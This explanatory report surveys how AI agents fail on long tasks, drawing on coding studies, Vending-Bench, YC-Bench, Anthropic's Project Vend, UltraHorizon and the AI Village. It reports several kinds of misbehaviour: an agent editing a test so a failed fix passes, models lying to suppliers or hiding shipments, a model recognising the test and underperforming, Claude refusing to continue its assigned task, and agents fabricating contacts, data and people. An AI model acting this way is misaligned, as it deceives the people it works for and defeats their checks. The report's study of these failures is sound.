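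Claude can save lessons to files and read them in later sessions. Meiklejohn also keeps a file of rules for it, which has grown to more than 500 lines. One rule tells Claude to try a fundamentally different approach after two failed attempts. He added it after Claude had tried the same broken fix eleven times in a row. He reports that new rules did not stop Claude from repeating old mistakes or making new ones.

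This is one developer's account of one project, and the notes were not the only problem. Claude had saved no note about an earlier time it skipped the automatic tests, so it had nothing to read before it skipped them again. Nobody had carried out a planned check of the new feature either. Meiklejohn also says the memory system prevented no mistakes, but he could not have noticed a mistake that a note prevented.

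In the anecdote, Git still contained the first fix after Claude removed it, but version history doesn't warn an agent that it is about to undo a repair. The new tests can catch the mistake if someone runs them after each change.

### Where tests miss a false belief

A test catches only errors that affect what it measures. In another of Meiklejohn's incidents, nothing happened when users tapped search results in the app. The existing tests checked the data the server returned, which was correct, but none of them tapped a result. Liu and colleagues describe the same problem with charts, where an agent may confirm that its code produces an image without checking that the image is right.

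When an agent writes its own tests, they can contain the same misunderstanding as its code. If it wrongly assumes dates arrive in the short format, it will probably test the code with short dates, and the tests will pass. An agent can also change a test to suit a faulty fix. In one case from Liu and colleagues, an agent whose fix had failed edited the test script, saying the new version would "better match real Django usage" (Django is a toolkit for building websites). *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* looked for this kind of evasion in newer agents and found no case in which an agent's edited tests passed while the original ones failed.

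An incomplete fix can pass even tests that professionals have checked. Liu and colleagues found 13 problems in which the human solution changed several files and a tool's solution also passed the tests. In 12 of them, the tool changed only one file. Some of these shorter fixes may be correct, but others may miss cases that the tests don't cover. Chen and colleagues conclude from other studies that a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench reflect weak tests or solutions that the model saw in training.

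Checking a run also requires knowing the task's requirements, because a website in the wrong folder can look fine until someone compares it with the instructions. Zhao and colleagues had a second model read the beginning of each run and judge whether the agent had already passed the point of lock-in. The model recognized 18.2% of such cases when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. Its alarms were usually right, but it almost never raised one before lock-in.

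### Work that runs for days

Coding agents can nevertheless work for several days and produce a finished program. *Harness-of-Harness* describes a system that runs existing coding agents in a repeated loop of planning, coding and testing. In one run of more than 70 rounds without human help, it built a first-person shooting game with a story, sound and playable levels. The agents may well have got stuck along the way, but never badly enough to stop the project.

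Parts of the design address the patterns described above. Each round adds a small piece that the system can check, so a wrong assumption should not spread through weeks of work. The system evaluates the work separately from the coding agent's own tests, so an exaggerated report is less likely to pass as progress. It also stores the project's history between rounds. It divides its effort between fixing old bugs and adding features, so one difficult bug need not take up the whole run.

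The developers also tested the system on three benchmarks with different models. After three rounds, its scores were on average 52% higher, in relative terms, than those of the same coding agents working alone. Three rounds presumably used more computation than a single run, which may explain part of the gain.

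## Simulated and real businesses

A bank balance is an external check on a business, much as a test suite is on a program, but it usually gives less information about the cause of a problem. A failing test points to a piece of code, whereas a balance can fall because of prices, stock, suppliers or the weather. Running a shop also takes months of small, easy decisions, and an agent can make nearly all of them in text, without navigating a physical or virtual space.

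### How Vending-Bench works

Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, had language models manage a simulated vending machine. The two founded Andon Labs, a company that tests how agents cope with long-running work. The agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, and trades like this:

1. It searches the web for popular products and for wholesalers near its address.
2. It emails the wholesalers. The next day, a language model writes their replies, using real information about each company.
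3. To order, it sends a list of products and quantities, a delivery address and an account number to charge.
4. The goods reach its storage a few days later, and an email tells it so.
5. It instructs a sub-agent, a second model that stands in for a worker on site, to fill the machine, set the prices and collect the cash.
6. The simulation calculates the day's sales and reports them the next morning.

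For every product, the simulation stores a reference price, a normal level of sales and a price elasticity, which determines how strongly sales react to the price. With an elasticity of −1.5 (an invented figure), a price 20% above the reference would cut sales by about 30%. The simulation then adjusts for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety on offer, and adds some randomness.

Each action advances the clock by five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning. It sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history (a token is a word or part of a word). For anything older, it has a scratchpad, a store of labeled entries and a database that it can search by meaning.

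A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, but it ends early if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth at the end, which counts its cash, the cash still in the machine, and unsold stock at the wholesale price. An agent that does nothing can pay the fee for 250 days, so stalling does little harm at first, as in a Pokémon cave.

### Good runs and failed runs of the same model

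Each model played five times, and one person played once:

| Player | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Average units sold | Average days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 86 |
| Person | $844 | $844 | 344 | 67 (end of the run) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 8 |
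| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 65 |

Sonnet increased its net worth in only three of its five runs, and in one run it sold nothing. In its best run, it tracked each product's stock and average daily sales and noticed that it sold more on weekends, a pattern the person never noticed. While Sonnet was still trading, it averaged about 15 sales a day, compared with the person's five.

The person had no prior knowledge of the task, played for five hours, and kept selling until the end. When asked afterwards, they thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however many times they played. That seems plausible, but a single run can't show how much people's results vary.

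Backlund and Petersson write that every model went bankrupt in at least one run, but no run of any model ended with a net worth below $157. In many of the failed runs, the agent probably still had money or stock and had stopped using it.

### From a late delivery to the FBI

The shortest Sonnet run lasted about 18 simulated days. It began with a small mistake about a delivery:

1. Claude believed that its order had arrived when it was still on the way. Agents in this test typically treat goods as delivered on the morning of the expected date, although the goods may come later that day.
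2. It told the sub-agent to fill the machine and got an error, because storage did not contain the goods.
3. It also got a rule wrong, and thought that the business would fail after ten days without sales. The real condition is ten days without paying the fee.
4. It searched for a support team that does not exist, wrote to an equally imaginary executive team about a "critical system failure", and then announced that it was closing the business.
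5. The $2 fee kept coming. Since Claude believed that the business no longer existed, it reported the charges to the FBI as automated theft. (The emails never left the simulation.)
6. The harness told it to carry on with its mission. At message 391, Claude refused because the business was dead, and it answered later reminders in the same way, at one point citing the laws of physics. Its last message, number 1,076, was blank.

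By Claude's count, the fee had cost it $24 and it had $476 left. It could have recovered by checking the storage again later or waiting for the delivery email.

This failure is mainly two persistent false beliefs, first that the goods had arrived and then that the business had closed. The fee was good evidence against the second, but Claude explained it as a crime, which made the false belief more elaborate. By then its history was full of statements that the business was dead, which resembles what the Gemini team calls context poisoning. The repeated refusals also look like a loop, though one that doesn't involve a map, in which Claude gives the same answer to the same reminder. Each refusal may have made the next one more likely, though the trace isn't enough to prove that.

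Other runs started with much the same mistake and ended differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before the goods came, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It emailed him every day threatening legal action, and shortened his deadline from 30 days to one second. Like Opus 4.5 at Erika's gym, it kept to one method, but each message also got more extreme. o3-mini searched for someone who could fix the delivery. It later began to write its tool requests as ordinary sentences, which the harness could not carry out, and kept doing so for about 1,300 messages.

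In another Sonnet run, Claude did not understand how to stock the machine. It blamed the resulting poor sales on the machine's location and looked into permits for a new one.

A few agents recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245 and then did nothing useful for hundreds of messages. It then reread an old delivery email, noted that the email was dated after its attempt to fill the machine, and concluded that the goods had been there since the delivery. It restocked and made some sales.

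### Was the context window full?

Backlund and Petersson tested whether the collapses coincided with a full context window. For each of nine models, they compared the average day on which the window filled up with the average day on which sales stopped. Sonnet's window was full by day 51, but the model kept selling until day 102. Haiku stopped selling on day 8, before its window filled up on day 32. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two days was only 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

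They conclude that growing input can't be the sole explanation. Their abstract goes further and suggests that the breakdowns do not stem from memory limits at all, but the correlation between the day a model stops selling and the day its context window fills depends too much on one model to support that. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 and would have filled its window on day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. That doesn't show that memory limits cause the breakdowns either, because a model that does more each day would both stop selling and fill its window after fewer days, whatever the cause of its collapse.

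Once the context window is full, the harness starts to drop the oldest text. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after that point, so forgetting may have contributed.

The traces are better evidence. An agent can mistake an expected delivery date for a delivery without forgetting anything, and it can correct the mistake by checking the storage again. More memory would not obviously help. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with a window of 60,000 tokens did worse than agents with 10,000, and both groups used their notes about equally often. But this test used one small model, with five runs per setting.

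Removing the daily fee didn't raise sales either. Without any pressure from costs, GPT-4o mini seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day.

### Vending-Bench 2 and the newest models

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the run to a full simulated year and scores only the final bank balance. The agent also faces harder conditions, since suppliers may overcharge it or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers can demand refunds. However, it gets better tools for notes and reminders.

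In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gave roughly these average balances, from a start of $500:

| Model | Approximate balance at the end |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 |

According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times as much as Astra earned. Andon Labs calculated this figure rather than measuring it from a person playing the game.

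The best models no longer seem to collapse. Andon Labs says they use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no decline. The scores are consistent with this. The leaderboard gives Astra's average a margin of $1,074, which would be more than three times as wide if one of its five runs had ended near zero. It is less clear whether weaker models still collapse. Grok 4.3 did about as badly as an agent that does nothing, which would run out of money before the end of the year, but either collapses or bad deals could explain its score.

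Some models made bad deals. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports two that Andon Labs found in runs of GPT-5.1. The model paid a supplier that had gone out of business, and it bought cans of soda for $2.40 each. These deals show poor judgment rather than a stall, because an agent that overpays is still trading.

More thinking did not reliably help. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting produced about five times as much reasoning text as Opus 4.7 did at the same setting. It filled its context window faster and went through more than twice as many compactions. It also made less money, though the extra compactions may not be the reason.

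Dishonesty has become a more prominent failure among the models at the top of the table. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its old distributor's prices. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up, so these lies are not memory errors. In its notes, Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Like the bad notes in the Cinnabar Mansion, this entry can keep guiding the agent long after the original decision, even though it contains no false claim about the world.

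A newer Claude model, Fable 5.2, recognized the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on an Andon Labs post, reports that the model recalled details of the sales formula from the original paper. It suspected a setup when a supplier closed and treated customer complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and came 12th. Its suspicion was largely correct, since the simulation does include dishonest suppliers and suppliers that close. But that was no reason to order less, because a wholesale discount raises the balance in the same way whether the wholesaler is real or simulated.

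### Rules that an agent writes and then breaks

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) has an agent run a startup for a simulated year with $200,000 and eight employees. The agent accepts contracts, assigns people to them, and lets the clock run to the next event. Every completed contract raises salaries, so the agent has to keep finding better-paid contracts.

About a third of the clients are traps. After the agent accepts one of their jobs, the work at least triples and the deadline becomes almost impossible to meet. The pay looks attractive, so the agent can identify these clients only from its own failures. The agent sees only the last 20 turns, but the harness also shows it its notes on every turn, so a failure to look up a rule in those notes can't explain why the agent breaks it.

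He and colleagues ran 12 models three times each. Five made a profit on average, and three of them ended with more than $1 million. They describe four models in detail:

| Model | Average final funds | Runs that ended in bankruptcy | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.27 million | 0 of 3 | Once accepted work from a client on its own blacklist |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $394,000 | 0 of 3 | Repeated the same four commands every turn and accepted 12 trap contracts |
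| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $103,000 | 2 of 3 | Broke its own rules and stopped updating its notes |
| Grok 4.20 | $14,000 | 2 of 3 | Described its problems accurately and did not act on them |

Opus rewrote its notes about 34 times per run. It first recorded how the simulation worked, then rules for its workflow, and by about turn 25 it was listing clients to avoid. In two-thirds of all runs, the notes never included such a list.

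On turn 7 of one run, Sonnet noted that it should take one contract at a time and first check that its staff could meet the deadline. On turn 8 it accepted four contracts without inspecting them. Over the run it averaged about seven contracts at once. Its notes also still listed $152,000 when the company was $3,000 in debt.

Grok warned in its notes that it had only a month's money left. With six days' money left, it accepted a job from a client for whom it had never successfully completed one. It also left another contract unfinished for 81 days without canceling it. This resembles how the older models kept using a search tool they had judged useless.

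He and colleagues attribute such cases to a gap between reasoning and execution. A simpler explanation may account for at least part of Sonnet's behavior. All the agents had instructions to run several contracts at once when possible, so Sonnet may have been following the prompt rather than its own note. The prompt also listed a cycle of commands to repeat every turn, and Gemini 3 Flash followed that cycle almost exactly. Flash still nearly doubled its money, so an agent that repeats a routine is not necessarily stuck.

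The paper calls use of the notes the strongest predictor of success. The three best models wrote far more notes than most of the others, but Sonnet wrote notes more often than GLM-5, which earned $1.21 million. Strong models may also be better at both taking notes and running a business. As in Vending-Bench, a longer window did not solve the problem. Of four models tested with 20 to 50 turns of history, three did best with 30 and one with 20, and all four did worse with more history than that. Each setting had only three runs, so the exact optimum is uncertain.

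In other simulations from 2026, agents also go bankrupt more often than they freeze. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a startup for 500 days, and most leading models struggle to avoid bankruptcy. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models ran an online retail business for a year, five times each. All 90 runs reached the end of the year or bankruptcy before the 4,000-turn limit, so no agent spent its turns deliberating without advancing the date, as Sonnet did after it closed its vending business.

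### A real shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop, which Andon Labs helped to build, consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude, nicknamed Claudius for this role, chose the stock, set the prices, kept notes and talked to customers on Slack, an office chat service. People from Andon Labs filled the shelves and posed as the wholesaler.

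Claudius lost money, much of it through bad judgment. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid because it quoted prices without looking up the cost. It also kept selling Coke Zero for $3 after a customer pointed out that the fridge next to it had Coke Zero for free.

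#### The blue blazer

Claudius also made false claims about itself and its business. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. On March 31, it referred to a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah. When a real employee pointed out that she didn't exist, Claudius threatened to look for another restocking service. Overnight, it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the cartoon The Simpsons.

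The next morning Claudius promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes. Claudius then sent many emails to Anthropic's security team. After it realized that the date was April 1, its notes described a meeting in which security told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human, as an April Fool's joke. The meeting never took place, but Claudius repeated the explanation to employees and went back to normal.

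The false belief persisted through several corrections but lasted less than a day. Unusually, a false note seems to have helped end it, perhaps because it gave Claudius a way to reconcile its earlier claims with the objections. Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode, though the setup misled Claudius in some ways, such as by telling it that it was using email when it was using Slack. This is a single case. The shop also kept running, so the episode was less of a stall than the collapse in the simulation.

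#### Discounts that came back

Employees constantly talked Claudius into discounts. One asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

The relapse resembles Sonnet 4.6 breaking its rule in YC-Bench, except that customers were pressing Claudius for discounts. Anthropic suspects that training Claudius to be helpful made it too willing to accept both the criticism and the next request for a discount. Forgetting is another possible cause, since Anthropic says learning and memory were substantial problems in this phase. The discounts would probably have stopped if customers had stopped asking, whereas the collapses in Vending-Bench happened without pressure from anyone.

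#### What procedures and a second agent changed

The shop continued with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Andon Labs was running more such machines by then, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports seven in the offices of AI companies and related firms. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), which covers the second phase, says that weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

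It credits procedures with much of the improvement. Claudius now had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Its quotes became higher and its delivery dates later, but both were more realistic. Claudius also got a record of its customers and orders, and its inventory list always showed what it had paid for each item, so it no longer had to remember costs to avoid selling at a loss.

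Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. It set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price. Seymour rejected over a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite its chief executive.

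Seymour was the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, just as the copy of Gemini that criticized Gemini's play shared Gemini's. Seymour and Claudius also sent each other messages all night. In one exchange, they congratulated each other on "eternal transcendence" after nearly 13 hours in which the business had taken in $527. Neither gave the other a reason to stop, and Anthropic had to end the habit with firmer instructions. A third agent, which designed and sold custom merchandise, helped the business more, possibly because its job was clearly separate.

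Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The customers had also grown tired of asking for discounts.

They still found ways to fool Claudius. During a vote on the chief executive's name, one employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius believed it. The name then became "Big Mihir", after a colleague called Mihir, and Claudius announced that Mihir was the new chief executive. Anthropic had to step in. The employee planted the false belief deliberately, and an agent can hold such a belief even when its memory works correctly, so checking the votes would have helped more than keeping better notes.

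Anthropic also let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test the system. Futurism writes that the reporters' kiosk started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

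## Open environments and research tasks

An agent that has to discover unknown rules or write a research paper must judge for itself whether it is making progress and when it has done enough, because it has no signal like a program's tests or a shop's bank balance. Researchers face a similar problem, because a single pass or fail reveals less about an agent's work as tasks get longer, as Chen and colleagues found in their survey.

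### Finding hidden rules

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraHorizon*, asked agents to work out the rules of three small artificial worlds:

- In Mystery Grid, the agent walks across a board of 100 squares with the letters A to E on them. Each letter changes the agent's score or energy according to a hidden rule. An A, for example, adds two points if the agent's step count is divisible by three and costs one point otherwise.
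- In Sequence Exploration, the agent enters two strings of five letters and sees what five hidden operations do to them, one after another. The result can also depend on how many experiments the agent has already run, so the same input may give different outputs.
- In the Alien Genetics Laboratory, the agent breeds creatures that have three copies of each gene instead of two. It has to find out how they inherit size, color and shell shape, and which combination of genes is lethal.

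The agent can take notes and run small programs. As in ARC-AGI-3, nobody tells it the rules, but here it has to describe them at the end instead of using them to win. It can submit only one description, which another model grades out of 100.

Standard runs averaged more than 60 tool calls. In the heaviest setting, runs averaged up to 433 calls in the genetics laboratory and about 180 to 260 in the other two worlds. These runs are long for a benchmark but far shorter than any of the big Pokémon stalls.

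The five models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.5, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B, all from 2025 or earlier. There seem to be no published scores for 2026 models, and Luo and colleagues name none in the abstract of the later conference version.

The best model averaged 14.3 points, while 33 people using the same tools averaged 26.5, which is still low. In Mystery Grid, people averaged 25.9 points, or about 1.3 of the five rules. They did best in the genetics laboratory, averaging 47.5 points, but the reported averages are consistent only if just two people did that task, while 17 did Mystery Grid and 14 did the sequences.

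#### When to stop

Agents often stopped too early when they could choose how many experiments to run. In Sequence Exploration, they averaged 54 to 99 tool calls when the number of experiments was fixed but only 18 to 25 when they chose it, and Qwen3's score fell by 6.4 points. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about 4 points in each of the other two worlds when it chose the number.

Longer runs did not reliably help either. In the genetics laboratory, DeepSeek-V3 cut its tool calls from 71 to 12 when it was free to stop, and its score rose slightly, so the other 59 calls apparently had not helped. GLM-4.5 did best there with 25 experiments, the smallest number tested. In Mystery Grid, its score peaked at 7.3 with 125 steps and fell to 6.6 with 150, but that difference is little more than one rule across 32 runs and could be chance.

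Luo and colleagues also varied the number of hidden rules in Mystery Grid, to find out whether GLM-4.5 failed because the rules were hard or because the task was long. The last row of this table follows from multiplying the score by the number of rules:

| Hidden rules | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of rules found | 34.4% | 14.1% | 9.4% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Average number found per run | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

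They conclude that length could be the main bottleneck. That may be right, since the agent found no more rules in total when there were more to find. But the results would be the same if one rule was fairly easy and the added ones were too hard for the model. GLM-4.5 also failed about two-thirds of the time when there was only one rule, so length can't be the whole explanation.

According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, researchers at Epoch AI had three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, play a complex board game and write down what they learned. The models had not improved after 30 attempts. In the summer of 2026, Epoch AI also recruited 15 people to learn the board game *Earthborne Rangers* under conditions similar to the agents'. It paid a bonus for a score of 10 or more, which it called "better than AI", so the agents had presumably scored below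 10.

### In-context locking

Luo and colleagues read the records of failed runs and sorted the failures into eight types. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models being tested, then labeled the runs, so some labels may be wrong.

| Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Repetitive looping | DeepSeek-V3 kept crossing blue creatures with white ones |
| Premature convergence | GLM-4.5 settled on a rule after six tests |
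| Incoherent planning | Qwen3 deleted ten creatures, then tried to breed two of them |
| Misuse of tools | DeepSeek-V3 tried to move in the direction "stay" and did so again much later, despite an error message |
| Memory problems | Kimi K2 entered AAAAA and BBBBB three times, although each string needs at least two different letters |
| Uncontrolled experiments | DeepSeek-V3 crossed creatures 4 and 5, then 6 and 7, then 8 and 9, instead of choosing pairs that would test an idea |
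| Error propagation | GLM-4.5 kept trying to breed creatures when the laboratory was full |
| Wrong model of the environment | An agent's idea of the rules keeps producing wrong predictions |

Several of these failures often occur in one run. In its loop, DeepSeek-V3 crossed a blue creature with a white one, wrote a note, looked up the offspring, and picked another blue and white pair. In each note, it claimed that the blue and white offspring confirmed incomplete dominance or co-dominance, in which both colors would show in a single creature. But every creature was either blue or white, which fits the true rule that blue dominates white. DeepSeek-V3 was looping, holding on to a false belief, and copying that belief into its notes. It also kept planning to investigate why some offspring died, then went straight on to the next cross. After a few generations, all the offspring were tiny with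 ridged shells, so it could learn very little about size or shape from further crosses.

In Sequence Exploration, GLM-4.5 responded to evidence against its rule by adopting another wrong one. Its original rule was that the first operation always merged the two strings starting with a letter from the second. When it entered the same pair of strings twice and got two different results, it reversed the order in its rule. A later test contradicted the new rule too. Since the input had not changed, GLM-4.5 should have looked for something else that had, such as the number of experiments it had run.

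Luo and colleagues attribute the failures to two causes. Sometimes the model lacks a necessary skill, such as planning an experiment. At other times it sticks to its early assumptions and habits even though it could do better, which they call in-context locking.

They support the second explanation with a measurement of token entropy, which describes how undecided a model is about the next small piece of text. If the model gives the possible continuations probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

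H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Entropy is 1 bit when two continuations are equally likely, 0.47 bits when one has a probability of 90% and the other 10%, and zero when the model is certain. In all three worlds, the median entropy in GLM-4.5's runs fell over time, then rose near the end, when the model wrote its final answer.

Locking would produce this pattern, but so would understanding the rules, which also makes an agent more certain. The instructions also told the agent to write its thought and plan in a fixed format at every step, and a model predicts a format more easily after seeing it many times. Comparing the entropy of successful and failed runs would help distinguish these explanations, but Luo and colleagues measured only this one model and do not report such a comparison.

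Another experiment in the same study is somewhat more convincing. When GLM-4.5's history approached the limit of its context window, the harness deleted everything except the instructions and prompted the agent to reread its notes. Luo and colleagues report that this worked better than letting the agent continue. The old transcript may have kept the agent working from its early ideas, though a shorter context could also have helped in other ways.

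### Agents with their own computers

In the AI Village, a project by AI Digest, agents from several companies each have their own computer, internet access and a Google account, and they share a group chat. From April to December 2025, 19 models worked on 16 goals, such as raising money for charity and reducing global poverty, for 20 to 80 hours each. The public can watch the agents and read their memories, much like on the Pokémon streams.

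In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to sell merchandise in an online store. The model spent most of two weeks unable to list a product because it kept clicking in the wrong place. The agents worked only two or three hours each weekday at that time, so this was roughly 20 to 30 hours of activity. Gemini believed it was trapped in a broken system and published a "plea for help".

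A misclick and a software bug can look the same to the agent, because in both cases nothing happens. Gemini recorded its failures in its memory as interface errors, so it treated the next misclick as a bug too. It could have tested whether the button was broken by asking another agent to click it.

Kozobarich and Horwitz report in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* that Gemini 2.5 Pro later acted as if its toolbar had a chat icon, though there was none. When it clicked the supposed icon's location, the calculator opened, and it treated this as another bug. They also report that Gemini once led the other agents through a week of debugging, during which the agents documented 26 supposed bugs. Kozobarich and Horwitz are long-time viewers with no connection to the project, and they describe their observations as far from rigorous.

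The project's director eventually told the agents that most of their problems were their own mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted this and wrote in its memory that its catalog of bugs was a product of its own errors. Gemini 3 Pro sensibly asked for a human volunteer to try to reproduce the bugs, and the volunteer could not. But it then recorded that it had disproved the bugs through its own testing, and left out the director's correction. Its conclusion was now right, but its memory note contained no reason to trust the director sooner next time.

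Later models got stuck less. Tekofsky writes that Gemini 3 Pro keeps going after setbacks without showing distress, and that Claude Opus 4.5 worked at nearly twice the pace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In an AI chess tournament, for example, Opus 4.5 played 15 matches and 3.7 Sonnet played eight. But even the late-2025 models often became less effective once they had done the most obvious tasks.

The village runs only one copy of each model, with one continuous memory, so it is unclear whether other copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro would also start blaming bugs, or whether this one did so because of a few unlucky early entries in its memory. The agents also had to use a mouse, which was a weak point for models from early 2025. Gemini might have listed its product without trouble if it could have used a text command.

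### How a false belief spreads

While the village agents were organizing a live event, OpenAI's o3 claimed to have a list of 93 contacts. The list did not exist, but every agent came to treat it as real and lost more than eight hours as a result. Tekofsky reports that o3 often made up plausible placeholder data when it could not find real data, and later forgot that the data was fake.

For the same event, o3 invented a budget, and the agents then looked for a venue they could rent with it. According to AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet negotiated with one venue before learning that the price was $7,500. The event eventually took place in a public park, with 23 people.

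Other models invented contacts too. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that over two weeks, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists. Most of the emails contained false claims. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had made up most of the addresses.

If only one agent holds a false belief, another agent can contradict it, and clearing the first agent's memory may be enough to remove it. A shared false belief is harder to correct because other agents keep repeating it. An agent that has dropped the belief may pick it up again in the group chat the next day, and the belief can persist after the agent that started it is gone.

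Agents can also mistake agreement for confirmation. Suppose, for example, that an agent thinks a contact list is equally likely to exist or not, so the odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that any other agent that has looked for the list is four times as likely to report that it exists when it does as when it doesn't. If four other agents have looked independently and all report that it exists, the odds rise to 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 to 1. But if one of them made the claim and three repeated it, there is only one piece of evidence, and the odds are 4 to 1. The agent judging the reports should then be 80% sure that the list exists, but it will be more than 99% sure if it counts the repetitions as separate evidence.

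To avoid this mistake, an agent needs to know where each claim came from. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* notes that repeated summaries drop this information. Asking o3 to open the contact list would probably have been enough in that case.

Agents also tend to go along with each other. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* reports that a scientist named Zou found that groups of agents look for a compromise even when they all know which one is the expert. So an agent that had checked and found no list might not have convinced the others.

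The belief in bugs spread through the village in a similar way. Kozobarich and Horwitz watched Claude agents, which had been among the most stable, begin to distrust their own computers after Gemini's confident technical reports. Some stopped attempting tasks they could probably have done. At one point the agents wrongly agreed that the staff had not spoken to them for two months.

Agents can pass goals to each other as well as beliefs. One week the village's assigned goal was to start a blog, but a viewer noticed that the agents were spending much of their time fixing configuration files for an old project. According to *The Best Lack All Conviction*, someone on the village's Discord server explained that o3 had been working on something of its own and had got the others to help.

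But sharing information can also help a stuck agent. In one competition, agents tried to win as many video games as they could in a week. They told each other in a shared chat which games they were beating, and those that switched to these games scored higher than they would have on their own. When the organizers repeated the competition without the chat, each agent stayed with the game it had started with.

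### Research papers that experts rejected

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* tested whether an agent can do the work behind a good research paper. The researchers took the main questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in the character of the data given to a certain kind of model. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for its own use and additional credit for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results.

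The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. Before the test, 9 of 11 experts had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors they could not fix. The only technical obstacle the agents did not overcome themselves was a bug in the harness, which the researchers patched.

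The authors gave the persona paper a 2 and the other paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents relied on hand-picked or artificial data, drew conclusions that their experiments did not support, and wrote papers that were hard to understand. However, the authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches.

The agents went wrong when they tested those ideas on small datasets and dropped them after weak negative results. They tried the most ambitious ideas first, so they were left with the least interesting ones. The persona agent had set aside about 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in 14 hours. It then argued that no detector of the kind it wanted could exist, a conclusion one reviewer called "a huge leap", and spent most of the remaining time on a paper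 about this negative result.

The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. In about 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewer. They could also hand the question to a fresh copy of the model that knew nothing about the failed attempts, but rarely did.

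Errors from helper agents did not spread here as they did in the village. The researchers found five cases in which a helper reported false results, and the main agent caught all of them. It had been told to check the helpers' work, whereas the village agents treated each other as colleagues. This fits Anthropic's report that agents have trouble when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy.

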